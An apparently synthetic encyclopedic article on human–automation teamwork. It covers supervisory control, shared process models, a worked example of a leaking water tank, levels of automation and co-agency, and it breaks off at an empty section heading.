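# Shared process models in human–automation teamwork, and supervision when a system's autonomy changes

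## Supervisory control and the models that people and machines hold of a process

Human–automation teamwork is the joint control of one process by people and machines. A process is anything under control that would change even if nobody acted, such as the level in a tank, the flight path of an aircraft or a running software task. A controller is a person or machine that observes the process and acts to keep it within limits. In airliners, chemical plants, ships and many cars, people and machines control the same process, either at the same time or in turn.

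Each controller acts on a process model, a representation of the process's present state and how it will respond. In a person, the process model is part of a wider mental model. In a machine, it may be a set of equations, a table of rules or a single stored number. A person and a machine have a shared process model when their two models agree well enough for each to predict the process and the other's next action. Accidents can happen when the models disagree, or when control passes from one controller to another faster than the models can be updated.

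This subject is part of human factors engineering, which studies how people and equipment work together. After the Second World War, its practitioners concentrated on dials and levers, and later on how a person and a machine behave as one coupled system. Then computers began to control the machines. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, a workshop report for the US National Research Council, Sheridan and Hennessy (1984) admitted that members of the profession were "neophytes" at designing systems in which a person oversees a computer that controls something else.

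### The control loop

A machine must keep the water in a tank at a level of 2.0 m while customers draw 5 litres a second. A sensor measures the level, and the machine opens the inlet valve a little if the reading is below the target or closes it a little if the reading is above. The new inflow changes the level, the sensor measures it again, and the cycle repeats. This is a closed control loop because the machine measures the result of each action and uses it to choose the next. An open-loop machine would set the inflow to 5 litres a second and never check the level.

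A loop that corrects errors cannot act until an error occurs. The cyberneticians Conant and Ashby (1970) illustrated this with a cow in *Every Good Regulator of a System Must Be a Model of That System*. A centre in the cow's brain raises heat production only after the blood has cooled, but nerves in the skin sense cold air and start the response before the blood temperature drops. A flow meter on the customers' pipe would give the tank controller the same advantage whenever demand rose, though it would not help with water escaping through a crack in the floor.

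### Supervisory control

Most operators of a modern plant tell a computer what level they want, and the computer adjusts the valve to maintain it. The MIT engineer Thomas Sheridan and his colleagues named this arrangement supervisory control, by analogy with a manager who gives staff general directions and gets summaries back. In Sheridan and Hennessy's strict definition, the computer closes a control loop of its own through sensors and effectors, and the person sets the starting conditions and adjusts them from time to time. Their broader definition also covers a computer that only condenses data for display or expands a command into detailed movements. The supervisor may not know whether the computer is closing a loop of its own, because he or she sees and acts through the computer in either case.

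Sheridan (1984), in *Interaction of Human Cognitive Models and Computer-based Models in Supervisory Control*, drew the arrangement as a chain of four units. For the tank they are:

- the supervisor, who sits in the control room;
- the human-interactive computer, here the console, which accepts commands in terms a person would use and displays the results;
- the task-interactive computer, here the valve controller, which runs the direct loop;
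- the process, here the tank.

One console can serve many valve controllers, and the link between console and controller may be slow or carry little data. These ideas grew from Sheridan and Verplank's *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (1978), where such links were a practical concern because the work dealt with remotely operated undersea vehicles and mechanical arms.

The supervisor's work has five phases: planning (deciding what level the tank should have tonight), teaching the computer (entering 2.0 m), monitoring the automatic operation and making small adjustments, intervening when something goes wrong or the job is finished, and learning from the experience. These phases feed back into one another at different speeds. Adjustments made while monitoring take effect almost at once, an intervention leads back to teaching the computer again after a longer interval, and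 what the supervisor learns changes the planning only slowly.

Sheridan's undated note *Automation* lists six functions instead of five, adding diagnosis between monitoring and intervening. The addition is useful because a supervisor who cannot tell what has gone wrong has little chance of intervening well.

### Why a controller needs a model

An action on a process takes effect later, so a controller has to act on an expectation of what will follow. Sheridan and Hennessy considered this ability to predict fundamental to control, and expected to find it in both the computer's model and the operator's mental model. Engineers can inspect the computer's model, but they have to infer the operator's, an art that Sheridan called "still very primitive".

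Sheridan also proposed measuring how definite a model is separately from how true it is. He called the first knowledge and defined it as the drop in entropy, or uncertainty, from a state in which every possibility looks equally likely. He called the second calibration and defined it as how well a model corresponds to a reference, which may be the truth or somebody else's model. One of his formulas for the mismatch is the relative entropy, the sum of q log(q/p) over all possible states, where p is the probability in the model being tested and q is the probability in the reference.

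Suppose an operator considers four possible conditions of the tank: sound, leaking slightly, leaking moderately and leaking badly. Total ignorance is log₂ 4, or 2 bits, of uncertainty. An operator who gives "sound" a probability of 97% and each of the others 1% has removed about 1.8 of those 2 bits, which in Sheridan's sense is a good deal of knowledge. If the tank is in fact leaking badly, the mismatch with the truth is log₂(1/0.01), or about 6.6 bits. If the operator had given a bad leak a probability of zero, the mismatch would be infinite. Sheridan noted that under Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating beliefs, no amount of evidence can change a probability of zero.

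### The good regulator theorem

Conant and Ashby wrote that their theorem changed model-making "from optional to compulsory", which is a far stronger claim than that models are useful. The title of their paper has become a slogan.

The theorem concerns a system whose events form a set S, a regulator whose actions form a set R, and outcomes Z that the two jointly determine. Regulation is optimal when the entropy of the outcomes, H(Z), is as low as possible, which makes the outcomes as predictable as they can be. Conant and Ashby proved that the actions of the *simplest* optimal regulator follow from a mapping h: S → R, which assigns one action to each event in the system.

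To prove this, suppose that in some state of the system an optimal regulator sometimes takes one action and sometimes another, and that the two lead to different outcomes. Shifting a little probability from one action to the other, in whichever direction makes the two outcomes' probabilities more unequal, would lower the entropy of the outcomes, so the regulator was not optimal. All the actions an optimal regulator takes in a given state must therefore lead to the same outcome. Keeping only one of them leaves the outcomes unchanged and gives a rule with one action per state.

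This result is much weaker than the slogan. Conant and Ashby conceded that other regulators can do equally well without being models, but dismissed them as "unnecessarily complex". Wentworth (2021), in *Fixing The Good Regulator Theorem*, pointed out that the proof gives the regulator perfect information about the system's state, so it never has to infer the state from partial evidence. He also objected that the theorem counts any function from states to actions as a "model", however trivial. In the tank example, let S be the total rate at which water leaves and R the inflow. The best rule is "inflow equals loss", which the theorem counts as a model of the tank even though it contains nothing about the tank's volume, pipes or cracks. The entropy criterion also does not depend on which water level people want, so a tank that stays at 0.3 m scores as well as one that stays at 2.0 m.

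Later work has rescued parts of the idea. *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents* (Virgo, Biehl and colleagues, 2025) counts an agent as a good regulator if, from some starting states, the agent and its environment stay within an acceptable set of states forever. It proves that an observer can always interpret such an agent as having beliefs about its environment that it updates with each sensory input. But these beliefs may be trivial, and they belong to the observer's interpretation as much as to the agent.

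Control theory has a narrower result, the internal model principle, which explains the tank better. As *The Algorithmic Regulator* (2025) summarises it, a controller can cancel a given class of disturbances exactly only if it contains a copy of whatever generates them. For a disturbance that jumps to a new constant value, the copy is an integrator, which keeps a running total of past errors. A valve controller with an integrator keeps opening the valve while the level is low and stops when the level returns to the target, so it can cancel a steady leak without containing any representation of a leak.

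Wentworth showed that an optimal regulator must store a model when information arrives in stages, storing it uses resources, and later information determines which of many different problems the regulator has to solve. Under these conditions, it must keep at least a full probability distribution over the states of the system. A valve controller always solves the same problem, but a supervisor may have to refill the tank, drain it, find a fault or shut down the plant, and learns which only when the time comes. Human operators are not optimal regulators, so the theorem does not strictly apply to them, but it gives a better reason than the slogan of 1970 for wanting a rich model in the control room.

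### A leak in the tank

If the tank has a floor area of 2 square metres, a shortfall of 1 litre a second lowers the level by 3 cm a minute. The operator's main display shows the level to one decimal place. The inflow is on a second page, which the operator can open but has had no reason to.

A crack opens and the tank loses 1 litre a second. The level dips by a few millimetres, the machine raises the inflow from 5 to 6 litres a second, and the level returns to target. The display reads 2.0 m throughout. Later the crack suddenly widens and the leak reaches 4 litres a second. Holding the level now takes an inflow of 9, but the valve is fully open at 8. The machine sounds an alarm and hands over control.

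| Stage | What is true (litres a second) | What the machine's model contains | What the operator believes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leak | 5 in, 5 out; level steady | Level on target; an inflow of 5 holds it | 5 in, 5 out; the tank is sound |
| Leak of 1 | 6 in, 6 out; level steady | Level on target; an inflow of 6 holds it; nothing about a leak | 5 in, 5 out; the tank is sound |
| Leak of 4 | 8 in, 9 out; level falling | Level below target; valve at its limit; nothing about a leak | 5 in, 5 out; the tank is sound |
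| Handover | 8 in, 9 out; level falling | The same values, but the machine no longer acts on them | The level reads 2.0 m, so perhaps the controller or the alarm is faulty |

At the handover the display still reads 2.0 m, and it will for about another 100 seconds, until the true level drops below 1.95 m. An operator who blames the controller and returns the valve to its usual 5 litres a second will make the level fall four times as fast, at 12 cm a minute. Even with the valve fully open, the level will keep falling unless the operator reduces the customers' draw by at least 1 litre a second or stops the leak. An operator who believes the tank is intact would not think to do either.

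The person's and the machine's models matched on the level almost to the end but differed on the inflow, the one number that indicated the leak. Neither model included the leak. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained that automatic control can "camouflage" a failure by counteracting its effects, so that no trend appears until the process is beyond control. She concluded that the automatic system should also monitor for unusual movements of the variables. Here, an alarm triggered by an inflow of 6 litres a second against a demand of 5 would have revealed the leak while the valve could still supply another 2.

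### Levels of automation, and sharing and trading control

How much of a job the machine does is a matter of degree. Sheridan and Verplank set out ten levels of automation, which Sheridan simplified in 1992 and Inagaki (2003), in *Adaptive Automation*, reproduces. In substance they are:

1. The computer gives no help and the person does everything.
2. The computer offers a complete set of options.
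3. It narrows the options down to a few.
4. It suggests one.
5. It carries out its suggestion if the person approves.
6. It gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts.
7. It acts, and always informs the person afterwards.
8. It acts, and informs the person only on request.
9. It acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person.
10. It decides and acts alone, ignoring the person.

Sheridan writes in *Modeling Human–System Interaction* that he and Verplank wanted their automation scale to counter the popular notion that a system was either automated or not. He says they never meant it to guide designers, though critics have faulted it for failing to do so.

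A machine can automate some functions more than others, so in 2000 Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens distinguished four functions that can each have their own level of automation: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision and implementing the action. Inagaki gives examples from the cockpit. Automation that acquires information may also filter it. If an engine catches fire during take-off, the fire bell may stay silent until the aircraft reaches, say, 400 feet. Analysis automation predicts or combines information, as when a terrain warning system colours the ground on a map by its height relative to the aircraft. The collision avoidance system TCAS selects a manoeuvre ("climb, climb, climb") but cannot fly it, so Inagaki puts it at level 4 for both decision and action. The tank controller is at level 8 for action, since the operator can look up the inflow but gets no notice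 when it changes. It is close to level 1 for analysis because it does not determine why the tank needs more water.

The scale combines automation, which is the work a machine does in place of a person, with autonomy, which is what the machine may decide or do without one. The machine may carry out the same action at levels 5 and 7, but the levels differ in whether it needs consent. The tank controller is highly automated because it operates the valve without a person, but it has little autonomy because it may not change the target or cut off a customer. If it had been allowed to reduce the customers' draw, it could have held the level without a handover. It is a separate question who should be able to grant or withdraw such freedom during operation.

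People and machines can also work on a function at the same time or take turns at it. Inagaki, following Sheridan, calls the first arrangement sharing of control. The machine may extend the person's capability, as power steering does, or relieve the person of part of the effort, as when a lane-keeping system adds torque to the driver's steering. The two may also partition the function, with the driver steering while the car controls its speed. In the second arrangement, trading of control, only one of them is responsible for the function at a time. Airline pilots usually handle both lateral and vertical navigation at take-off, often give both to the automation in cruise, and may take back either one during the descent. Researchers still dispute whether sharing or trading suits driving better. In *Shared control versus traded control in driving*, de Winter, Petermeijer and Abbink (2022) framed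 the question as a debate about the pitfalls of automation.

### The ironies of automation

The tank's handover is a trade of control, and it comes at the worst time for the person who takes over. Bainbridge explained that this timing follows from how designers divide the work. A designer who regards the operator as unreliable automates whatever can be automated and leaves the operator two jobs, monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

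Bainbridge cited vigilance experiments going back to Mackworth in 1950 showing that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. If an automatic alarm is used instead, somebody must notice when the alarm fails. And if a computer is used because it can decide faster and on more variables than a person, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can at best judge whether they look acceptable.

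Taking over manual control requires skills that monitoring does not exercise. An experienced operator moves a process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, while a novice makes it oscillate around the target. Manual skill fades without use, so after enough time spent monitoring, an expert who takes over controls the process like a novice, at a time when it is already behaving abnormally. Knowledge of how the plant behaves also fades, and it develops only through practice with feedback. Bainbridge reported a worry that the automated plants of her day depended on the skills of operators who had once run them by hand, and that the next generation could not be expected to have those skills.

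Even a well-practiced operator needs time to understand the current state of the process. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the plant was doing. By contrast, the operator of the leaking tank gets only an alarm and a display that reads 2.0 m.

Her short paper argues from other people's studies, mostly of process plants, rather than from new experiments. The evidence is firmest on attention and manual skill. Her remedies are practical but partial. Operators could control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator, though no simulator can reproduce a fault nobody has foreseen. Where a failure develops within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought the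 plant should not be built. Her last irony is that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need a person, may be the ones that require the most spending on operator training.

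## Co-agency: treating people and machines as one controlling system

Bainbridge traced many of the operator's difficulties to how designers divide work between people and machines. In 1983, the year her paper appeared, the psychologists Erik Hollnagel and David Woods questioned the division itself. They proposed treating the operator and the machine as one system that controls a process, and judging a design by how well that system keeps control. They called the new field cognitive systems engineering.

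In *Cognitive Systems Engineering*, Baxter (2011) says three problems prompted the field. Computers were making workplaces more complex, organisations were introducing the new technology badly, and the available models treated people as fairly simple processors of information. Baxter cites the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant as an example of the failures that followed.

### What counts as a joint cognitive system

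Hollnagel and Woods changed their definition of a cognitive system. *Engineering cognitive systems* (2017) quotes an early version that required goal-oriented behaviour "based on symbol manipulation" and on knowledge of the world. *Cognitive systems engineering* (Hollnagel and Woods, 1999), a reprint of their founding 1983 paper, described an adaptive system that uses knowledge of itself and its environment to plan and modify its actions.

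By their 2005 book, *Joint Cognitive Systems*, they had dropped the symbols. In *Cognitive systems*, a review of the book, Bade (2008) gives the later definition: a system that can modify its behaviour on the basis of experience to achieve "specific anti-entropic ends". An anti-entropic end is order that would decay if nobody maintained it, such as a level of 2.0 m in a tank that customers draw from. The definition covers people, most other living things, organisations and some machines. The tank's valve controller is a borderline case, because its only experience is a running total of past errors.

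A joint cognitive system needs more than one member, so two people qualify, as does a person with a pencil. Baxter explains that engineers would learn little from the pencil example, so practitioners concentrate on joint systems with at least one of three properties: getting a response takes more than a simple action, the artefact is partly unpredictable, or the artefact involves a process that moves at its own pace.

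Hollnagel and Woods draw the boundary of a joint system by function. In *Human factors in control*, Hollnagel (2023) asks whether each candidate for inclusion matters to the system's ability to keep control, and whether the system can effectively control it. In the tank example, the inlet valve meets both conditions and must be included. How much customers draw matters, but if the operator can only phone and ask them to use less, it stays outside the boundary and the system controls it indirectly. The control-room lights are controllable but irrelevant, so the analyst may include them or not. Traffic on the road outside meets neither condition.

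The boundary also depends on the purpose of the analysis. Someone studying tonight's shift can leave out the engineer who put the inflow on the display's second page, but an accident investigator should include that engineer. The drawback is that two competent analysts can set different boundaries for the joint system at the same plant and reach different conclusions about it.

### From interaction to co-agency

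The conventional model of a person using a machine represents them as two boxes. The machine sends information through displays, and the person processes it and sends commands back through controls. Hollnagel objects that this model treats both as reactive, although people also act on what they expect to happen. It also leads designers to study the exchange between the two, such as whether the operator can read the display and work the controls.

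The alternative is co-agency, in which the person and the machine act on the process together and designers ask whether the pair can keep it within limits. The leaking tank shows that a design can succeed at exchanging information and still fail to keep the process within limits. The display was correct to the one decimal place it showed, the operator read it correctly, and the two exchanged exactly the information the designer had intended, but together they still lost control of the level.

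Hollnagel and Woods borrowed a distinction from the philosopher Don Ihde to explain how this happens. In an embodiment relation, a machine extends the person's own abilities, as a blind person's cane extends touch. In a hermeneutic relation, the machine interprets the process, and the person learns the interpretation instead of the process. Bade quotes their warning that an operator may then have only "representation-dependent shallow knowledge". The tank operator's belief in 2.0 m was an example. Hollnagel and Woods wanted designers to aim for embodiment, but nobody can feel the neutron flux in a reactor, so operators of many processes will always need some interpretation.

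### Four modes of control

Hollnagel's Contextual Control Model describes how well a joint system is controlling a process at a given moment. It is a cycle: the controller's understanding guides its actions, the actions and outside disturbances change the process, and feedback changes the understanding. The quality of control varies with how much time the controller believes it has and how far ahead it can see. Woltjer, Rankin and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating flight crew strategies to cope with unexpected events*, summarise the four modes that Hollnagel and Woods distinguish:

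| Mode | Goals | Time that seems available | Evaluation of results | Basis for the next action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scrambled | One | Inadequate | Rudimentary | Random |
| Opportunistic | One or two, competing | Just adequate | Concrete | Habit or association |
| Tactical | Several, but limited | Adequate | Detailed | Plans or experience |
| Strategic | Several | Abundant | Elaborate | Models or predictions |

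A controller who sees a problem coming has more time to deal with it, and that extra time makes it possible to look further ahead. Lack of foresight and lack of time also make each other worse. The tank operator who responds to an unexpected alarm by returning the valve to its usual 5 litres a second is acting out of habit, which is the opportunistic mode. This makes the level fall faster, which leaves less time for the next decision, and the operator may slide into the scrambled mode.

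The strategic mode is the only one in which the controller chooses actions mainly from models and predictions. A supervisor can therefore have an excellent process model but no chance to use it.

### Four loops and a driver with cruise control

People often control a process on several time scales at once. A driver may be holding a lane, overtaking a lorry and watching the fuel gauge. In earlier models of driving, control moved from one level to another, so only one level was active at a time. Hollnagel's Extended Control Model has four loops that run simultaneously. Hollnagel, Nåbo and Lau (2003) applied it to a driver and a car in *A Systemic Model for Driver-in-Control*, as part of a project at Saab.

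The targeting loop sets the destination and the criteria for the journey, such as an arrival time. The monitoring loop keeps track of the car's condition, road signs and hazards, and produces plans. The regulating loop turns the plans into a target speed, a position and a distance from other traffic. The tracking loop makes the small corrections that keep the car at those values. Each loop supplies goals to the ones below it and usually gets feedback from them.

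Hollnagel and colleagues rated the scope for automation as high in tracking, medium in regulating and low in the other two loops. Those ratings describe the cars of 2003, and driverless taxis now automate most of the monitoring as well. The paper does not work through cruise control, but its definitions of the loops make it possible to place a driver who uses it:

| Loop and typical duration | Ordinary cruise control | Adaptive cruise control | After the adaptive system switches off |
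|---|---|---|---|
| Targeting (minutes, mostly before the trip) | Driver chooses destination and arrival time | Driver | Driver |
| Monitoring (10 minutes to the whole trip) | Driver watches traffic, signs and fuel | Driver also watches the system | Driver also works out why it switched off |
| Regulating (1 second to 1 minute) | Driver sets 100 km/h and judges the gap ahead | Driver sets a maximum speed and a gap; car chooses a speed that keeps the gap | Driver chooses the speed and judges the gap |
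| Tracking (under 1 second) | Car holds the speed; driver steers | Car holds speed and gap; driver steers | Driver controls speed and steers |

Ordinary cruise control takes over speed corrections that a skilled driver makes with almost no attention, so it saves little mental work. Adaptive cruise control also takes over judgements about the car in front. If it switches off in heavy rain, the driver must resume work in both control loops at once. The driver has to go from watching the traffic over minutes to making corrections within a second, and the rain also makes the traffic harder to watch.

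Work also shifts between the driver and the car when the car's autonomy rises. If the car starts reading speed-limit signs and adopting the limits, it takes over part of the monitoring, but the driver now has to check that it reads the signs correctly. The driver's workload therefore does not fall by the full amount the car takes on.

Disturbances can spread between loops in either direction. A driver who leaves later may take more risks when overtaking, and an active safety system that suddenly intervenes in tracking may disrupt regulating or even monitoring. Hollnagel and colleagues wanted engineers to assess a new feature in the loop it was meant for and then look for effects in the others. Monkhouse, Habli and McDermid have since extended joint cognition to highly automated driving and tried their model on scenarios for three driver-assistance systems.

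### Overlapping functions and the trouble with substitution

In 1951 the psychologist Paul Fitts and his colleagues listed what people and machines each do better, under headings such as speed, memory and reasoning. Designers have used such lists to assign each function to whichever performs it better. Hollnagel calls this the compensatory principle. He contrasts it with the cruder left-over principle, under which people do whatever engineers cannot automate, and with his own principle, complementarity.

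Complementarity is meant to sustain people's ability to control the process. It leads to function congruence, in which designers give people and machines overlapping functions so that the joint system can redistribute them as needs change. Both the tank's operator and its controller could then compare the inflow with the demand and reduce the customers' draw. When the valve reached its limit, the controller could cut the draw while the operator looked for the leak.

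Overlap costs more and can cause confusion. If each partner assumes the other is reducing the draw, neither will, and if both reduce it, customers lose more water than necessary. Function congruence therefore depends on a shared process model even more than a fixed division of work does.

Dekker and Woods criticized the list method in 2002, arguing that a machine cannot simply be substituted for a person. A designer who automates a task to remove a human weakness also changes the remaining tasks, and people adapt their skills and routines, often in ways the designer did not expect. A list of who does what cannot represent these changes. They wanted designers to ask how people and machines would work together.

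Hollnagel describes the side effects more specifically by separating detecting a problem from correcting it. If a person detects and a machine corrects, control improves, but the person may stop understanding the process. If a machine detects and a person corrects, the work becomes less monotonous, but the person's attention may decline. If the machine does both, the system works well in the conditions its designers planned for, but people lose understanding and skill.

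Inagaki applied the idea to road traffic, calling it "human–technology coagency", but kept asking who has authority over an action and who is responsible for it. Under human-centred automation, a doctrine from aviation, the person normally has final authority. Inagaki argued that even within this doctrine a machine may have authority to act when doing so improves safety or reduces damage. He also treated drivers' excessive trust in assistance systems as a problem whose form depends on the system's design. A joint system still needs rules for resolving conflicts between the person and the machine, and co-agency alone does not provide them.

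### Two studies in a flight simulator

Woltjer and colleagues applied both of Hollnagel's models to airline crews in a full-flight research simulator at NLR, the Netherlands Aerospace Centre. They used data from 12 crews flying a simulated Boeing 747 and 10 flying an Airbus A330.

The 747 crews had to abandon a landing because of wind and poor visibility. The autopilot then stopped following the heading they had set, and a bird strike disabled one engine and damaged two more. The A330 crews had an overheating engine, and then a lightning strike made the automatic thrust control unreliable. The scenario's designers had invented this fault, and no manual covered it. A storm was also approaching Amsterdam, where the crews had taken off, but the weather was better at other airports.

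The researchers used video and audio recordings to assign the crews' activities to the four loops. They also judged the control modes of the Boeing 747 crews. Three industry experts scored each crew by the percentage of expected actions it carried out. The main comparisons cover nine crews in each study.

In the 747 study, crews in better control modes generally scored higher. While handling the damaged engines, the three crews in fully tactical or strategic modes carried out 57–71% of seven expected actions, compared with 14–57% for the other six. On the second approach, the four crews in those modes scored 63–75%, compared with 0–63% for the other five.

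A crew's mode could also change within a flight. One crew handled the engines opportunistically and scored 29%. It gave itself more time on the second approach, reached tactical and strategic control, and scored 75%. Another crew left itself short of time by turning towards the runway early, and scored 14% and 13%. This fits Hollnagel's claim that control depends on the situation, which a crew partly creates for itself.

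Higher-scoring crews moved regularly between the loops. They noticed a symptom, discussed it, changed the plan if necessary, acted and checked the result. Weaker crews got stuck. One discussed its engines at length without acting, while others acted without reconsidering where they were going. Crews differed in a similar way in their use of the autopilot. Two switched it off after it failed and never reconsidered using it. Another had switched it off before the fault, so it never experienced the failure, and later turned the autopilot back on to reduce its workload.

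Most of the higher-scoring A330 crews gathered information early and landed in Brussels. Crews that landed in Amsterdam tended either to get absorbed in short-term problems or to choose the airport quickly with little information. In the five minutes after deciding to cancel the flight, direct actions made up 48% of the Amsterdam crews' activities and 24% of the Brussels crews', and planning made up the rest.

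These results are weaker evidence for the models than they appear. Woltjer and colleagues ran no statistical tests, because their scales were not suited to them. They chose the nine 747 crews from near the top and bottom of the experts' scores, which makes a correspondence look stronger than it would across all crews. In the A330 study, one of the six expected actions used for the score was to avoid landing in Amsterdam, so a crew's choice of airport affected its score. Without that item, the higher-scoring group carried out three to five of the other five actions and the lower-scoring group two or three. Careful evaluation and planning also counted toward both strategic control and the experts' scores. The studies show that trained observers can use Hollnagel's models to describe how crews gain and lose control, but they do not test whether the models can predict it.

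### The dispute over levels of automation

Co-agency also conflicts with the levels of automation that Sheridan and Verplank introduced. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) observed in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics* that approaches as different as supervisory control and adaptive automation all use levels to measure a machine and allocate tasks. They proposed designing for interdependence instead, starting from what the person and the machine need from each other.

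Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) continued the criticism in *The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"*, after a US Defense Science Board task force reported on autonomy in military systems. They argued that autonomy has more than one dimension. A machine's ability to manage without help is different from its freedom to direct itself, so a single number cannot express both.

The engineer David Kaber defended levels of automation in 2018, arguing that anyone who builds an automated system has to specify what the person does, what the machine does and under what conditions, and that levels offer a ready vocabulary for this. He conceded that experiments on them have produced conflicting results. As a remedy, Kaber (2019), in *Some recent advances in human-automation interaction design methods and future research directions*, called for adding descriptions of how people respond to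 each level, and gave as an example a more fully specified version of the SAE engineering society's levels for automated vehicles. EE World Online's *Researchers challenge the levels of automation framework in automated vehicles* lists conceptual criticisms that his paper noted, including that levels do not identify who is responsible for outcomes.

In *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, a reply in the same journal issue, Jamieson and Skraaning argued that more detail would not fix a faulty concept. They re-examined a 2014 meta-analysis by Onnasch and colleagues, which had found that more automation improves routine performance but makes failures harder to handle. Only four of its 18 studies had participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning added their own experiment with licensed nuclear operators to these four and correlated the degree of automation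 with routine performance in each study. The rank correlation was zero in three studies, 1 in another and about −0.8 in the last.

They also reported experience from industry. Several airlines had trained pilots to use rigidly defined levels, but dropped the levels because pilots select the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight management system in many different combinations. At a 2014 workshop on oil drilling, a speaker asked whether anyone found levels useful for automating drilling, and nobody said yes.

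Five studies are a small basis for rejecting a theory. The method behind the correlations also treats conditions as tied when their differences are not statistically significant, so a correlation of zero may only mean that a study had too few participants to detect an effect. Jamieson and Skraaning had doubts about this method themselves, but their evidence still makes it hard to justify choosing a level of automation for a nuclear plant or a cockpit based on experiments with students. Kaber is right that engineers need a specification, but it can state who acts on each function, who may veto and when these roles change, instead of using a ladder of levels.

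### What co-agency predicts, and who is responsible

Critics can ask the same question about co-agency that Jamieson and Skraaning asked about levels of automation. Co-agency does imply that people who no longer detect and correct problems should lose track of the process, and that a change in one loop should disturb others. But Hollnagel does not say how large these effects will be or how much overlap between functions is enough. Neither simulator study compared a cockpit designed for co-agency with an ordinary one.

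His design rules also retain some of the method he criticises. He advises giving the joint system enough capability to reach its goals and anticipate events, but then compares people and machines as a Fitts list does, saying that people are good at anticipatory control and machines at compensatory control.

Another limitation of co-agency is that it does not distinguish between the two partners' process models. Bade notes that Hollnagel rejected the "mental models" approach to research on human error. Treating the operator and the tank controller as one system shows that the pair lost control, but explaining why requires separating them, because only one of their process models included the rise in inflow. Co-agency works best for deciding what a design must achieve, but finding out how the design could fail still requires analyzing each partner's process model.

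Responsibility is a harder problem, since nobody can discipline or sue a joint cognitive system. Hollnagel's approach encourages investigators to look past "human error" and ask how the display, the training and the controller's limits contributed. He argued in 1983 that human error cannot be observed in the way decision making can. But treating everything as one system also lets a manufacturer spread the blame. Levels of automation do not settle responsibility either, so a designer who uses either approach needs to state separately who has authority and who answers for the result.

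Co-agency has an advantage over many newer theories of teamwork because a joint cognitive system can contain other joint cognitive systems. *Designing human-AI systems for complex settings* (2023) points out that current models of human–machine teaming tend to assume one person and one machine, while the response to a pandemic or a large wildfire involves many teams and machines. Hollnagel treats pilots and cockpit automation as one joint system within the larger system of air traffic management.

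### Tool or teammate

Some of the same researchers describe a well-designed machine as a team member. Johnson and colleagues wanted machines to work less like tools and more like teammates. Christoffersen and Woods (2002), in *How to make automated systems team players*, named observability and directability as the two basic requirements for cooperation. Bade also cites Woods's law that two partners are not cooperating if one of them does all the work.

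The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman considers "teammate" a misleading goal. He argues that people on a team share responsibility, which a machine cannot bear, and that designers who model machines on human colleagues may overlook what computers do better. He prefers powerful tools and remotely operated devices that leave people in control. Groom and Nass raised a different objection in 2007, that robots lack the humanlike mental models and sense of self that make human teammates trustworthy.

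The two sides disagree less about design than about whether to call it teamwork. A machine can show what it is doing and accept redirection without having loyalties or intentions, as a good power tool does. The word matters more if it leads an operator to expect a machine to notice trouble outside its task or to speak up when it is unsure, as a colleague would. The tank controller did neither until its valve was fully open. Jamieson and Skraaning, though sympathetic to the teamwork metaphor, warned against basing a whole theory of automation on a single idea such as teamwork or trust.

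Hollnagel uses "co-agency" to describe a joint system's control of a process. A valve controller that stores a single number can take part in co-agency in this sense, whether or not anyone would credit it with initiative. The term therefore does not require the teammate metaphor, although recent uses can suggest that it does. In writing about education and creative work, "human–AI co-agency" often means that a person and a generative AI system both contribute initiative to something like an essay, and the debate is about how much the person should leave to the system.

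## How people and machines build and keep a shared model of the process

Designers who treat a person and a machine as one controlling system still have to make sure that both have the same model of the process. In the tank example, the operator's model and the valve controller's model came to differ on the inflow. Research on human teams, conversation and air traffic control suggests several ways to make two such models match and to keep them matched.

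### What the partners have to share

A person and a machine that control a process together need to agree on five things:

| What they share | Example from the tank |
|---|---|
| State of the process | The level is 2.0 m and the inflow is 6 litres a second |
| Goals and limits | Hold the level at 2.0 m; the valve can supply at most 8 litres a second |
| Current plan | A new customer starts drawing water at 22:00 |
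| Who holds which function | The controller moves the valve; only the operator may cut off a customer |
| Each partner's abilities and present condition | The valve has 2 litres a second in reserve; the operator has been busy elsewhere for an hour |

The operator and the controller need compatible answers to the questions on which their joint work depends, such as how much more water the valve can supply, but they do not need identical models. Each model can include details the other partner has no use for, such as the controller's running total of past errors or the operator's memory of a pipe that burst last winter. A machine that copied the operator's model exactly would also copy its mistakes, so neither partner could correct the other.

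Jonker, van Riemsdijk and Vermeulen (2010) built on this idea by defining two models as shared to the extent that they lead to the same answers to a set of questions about the task and the team, regardless of their internal structure. Andrews, Lilly and colleagues report in *The role of shared mental models in human-AI teams* (2022) that most researchers also prefer to compare expectations, because expectations let partners coordinate.

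### Shared mental models

The idea of a shared mental model comes from research on human teams. Around 1990 the psychologists Janis Cannon-Bowers, Eduardo Salas and Sharolyn Converse wanted to explain how expert teams coordinate with hardly a word. They proposed that the members have similar models of their work and of each other, so each can anticipate what the others will need. They distinguished up to four models in each person's head:

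- a task model of what the team has to do and what could happen;
- an equipment model of how the technical systems work;
- a team model of what the other members are like;
- a team interaction model of roles and of who tells whom what.

Later authors usually merge these into a task model and a team model, as Chen, Yoon and colleagues (2025) do in their survey *Advancing Human-Machine Teaming*. The tank operator had a reasonable task model but a poor team model, because they did not know that the controller would compensate for a leak without reporting it.

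People start with different models and bring them together through training, practice and talk. Andrews and colleagues cite a 2011 study by Van den Bossche and others in which teams that argued out their differences of interpretation developed more similar models, while building on each other's ideas had no significant effect. If the same holds for machines, a machine that accepts whatever the operator enters without comment removes a useful way to discover that its model differs from the operator's.

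Partners also have to keep their shared model up to date. Two pilots who see the same storm can do this without speaking, but partners who see different things have to communicate.

### Common ground and the duty to signal trouble

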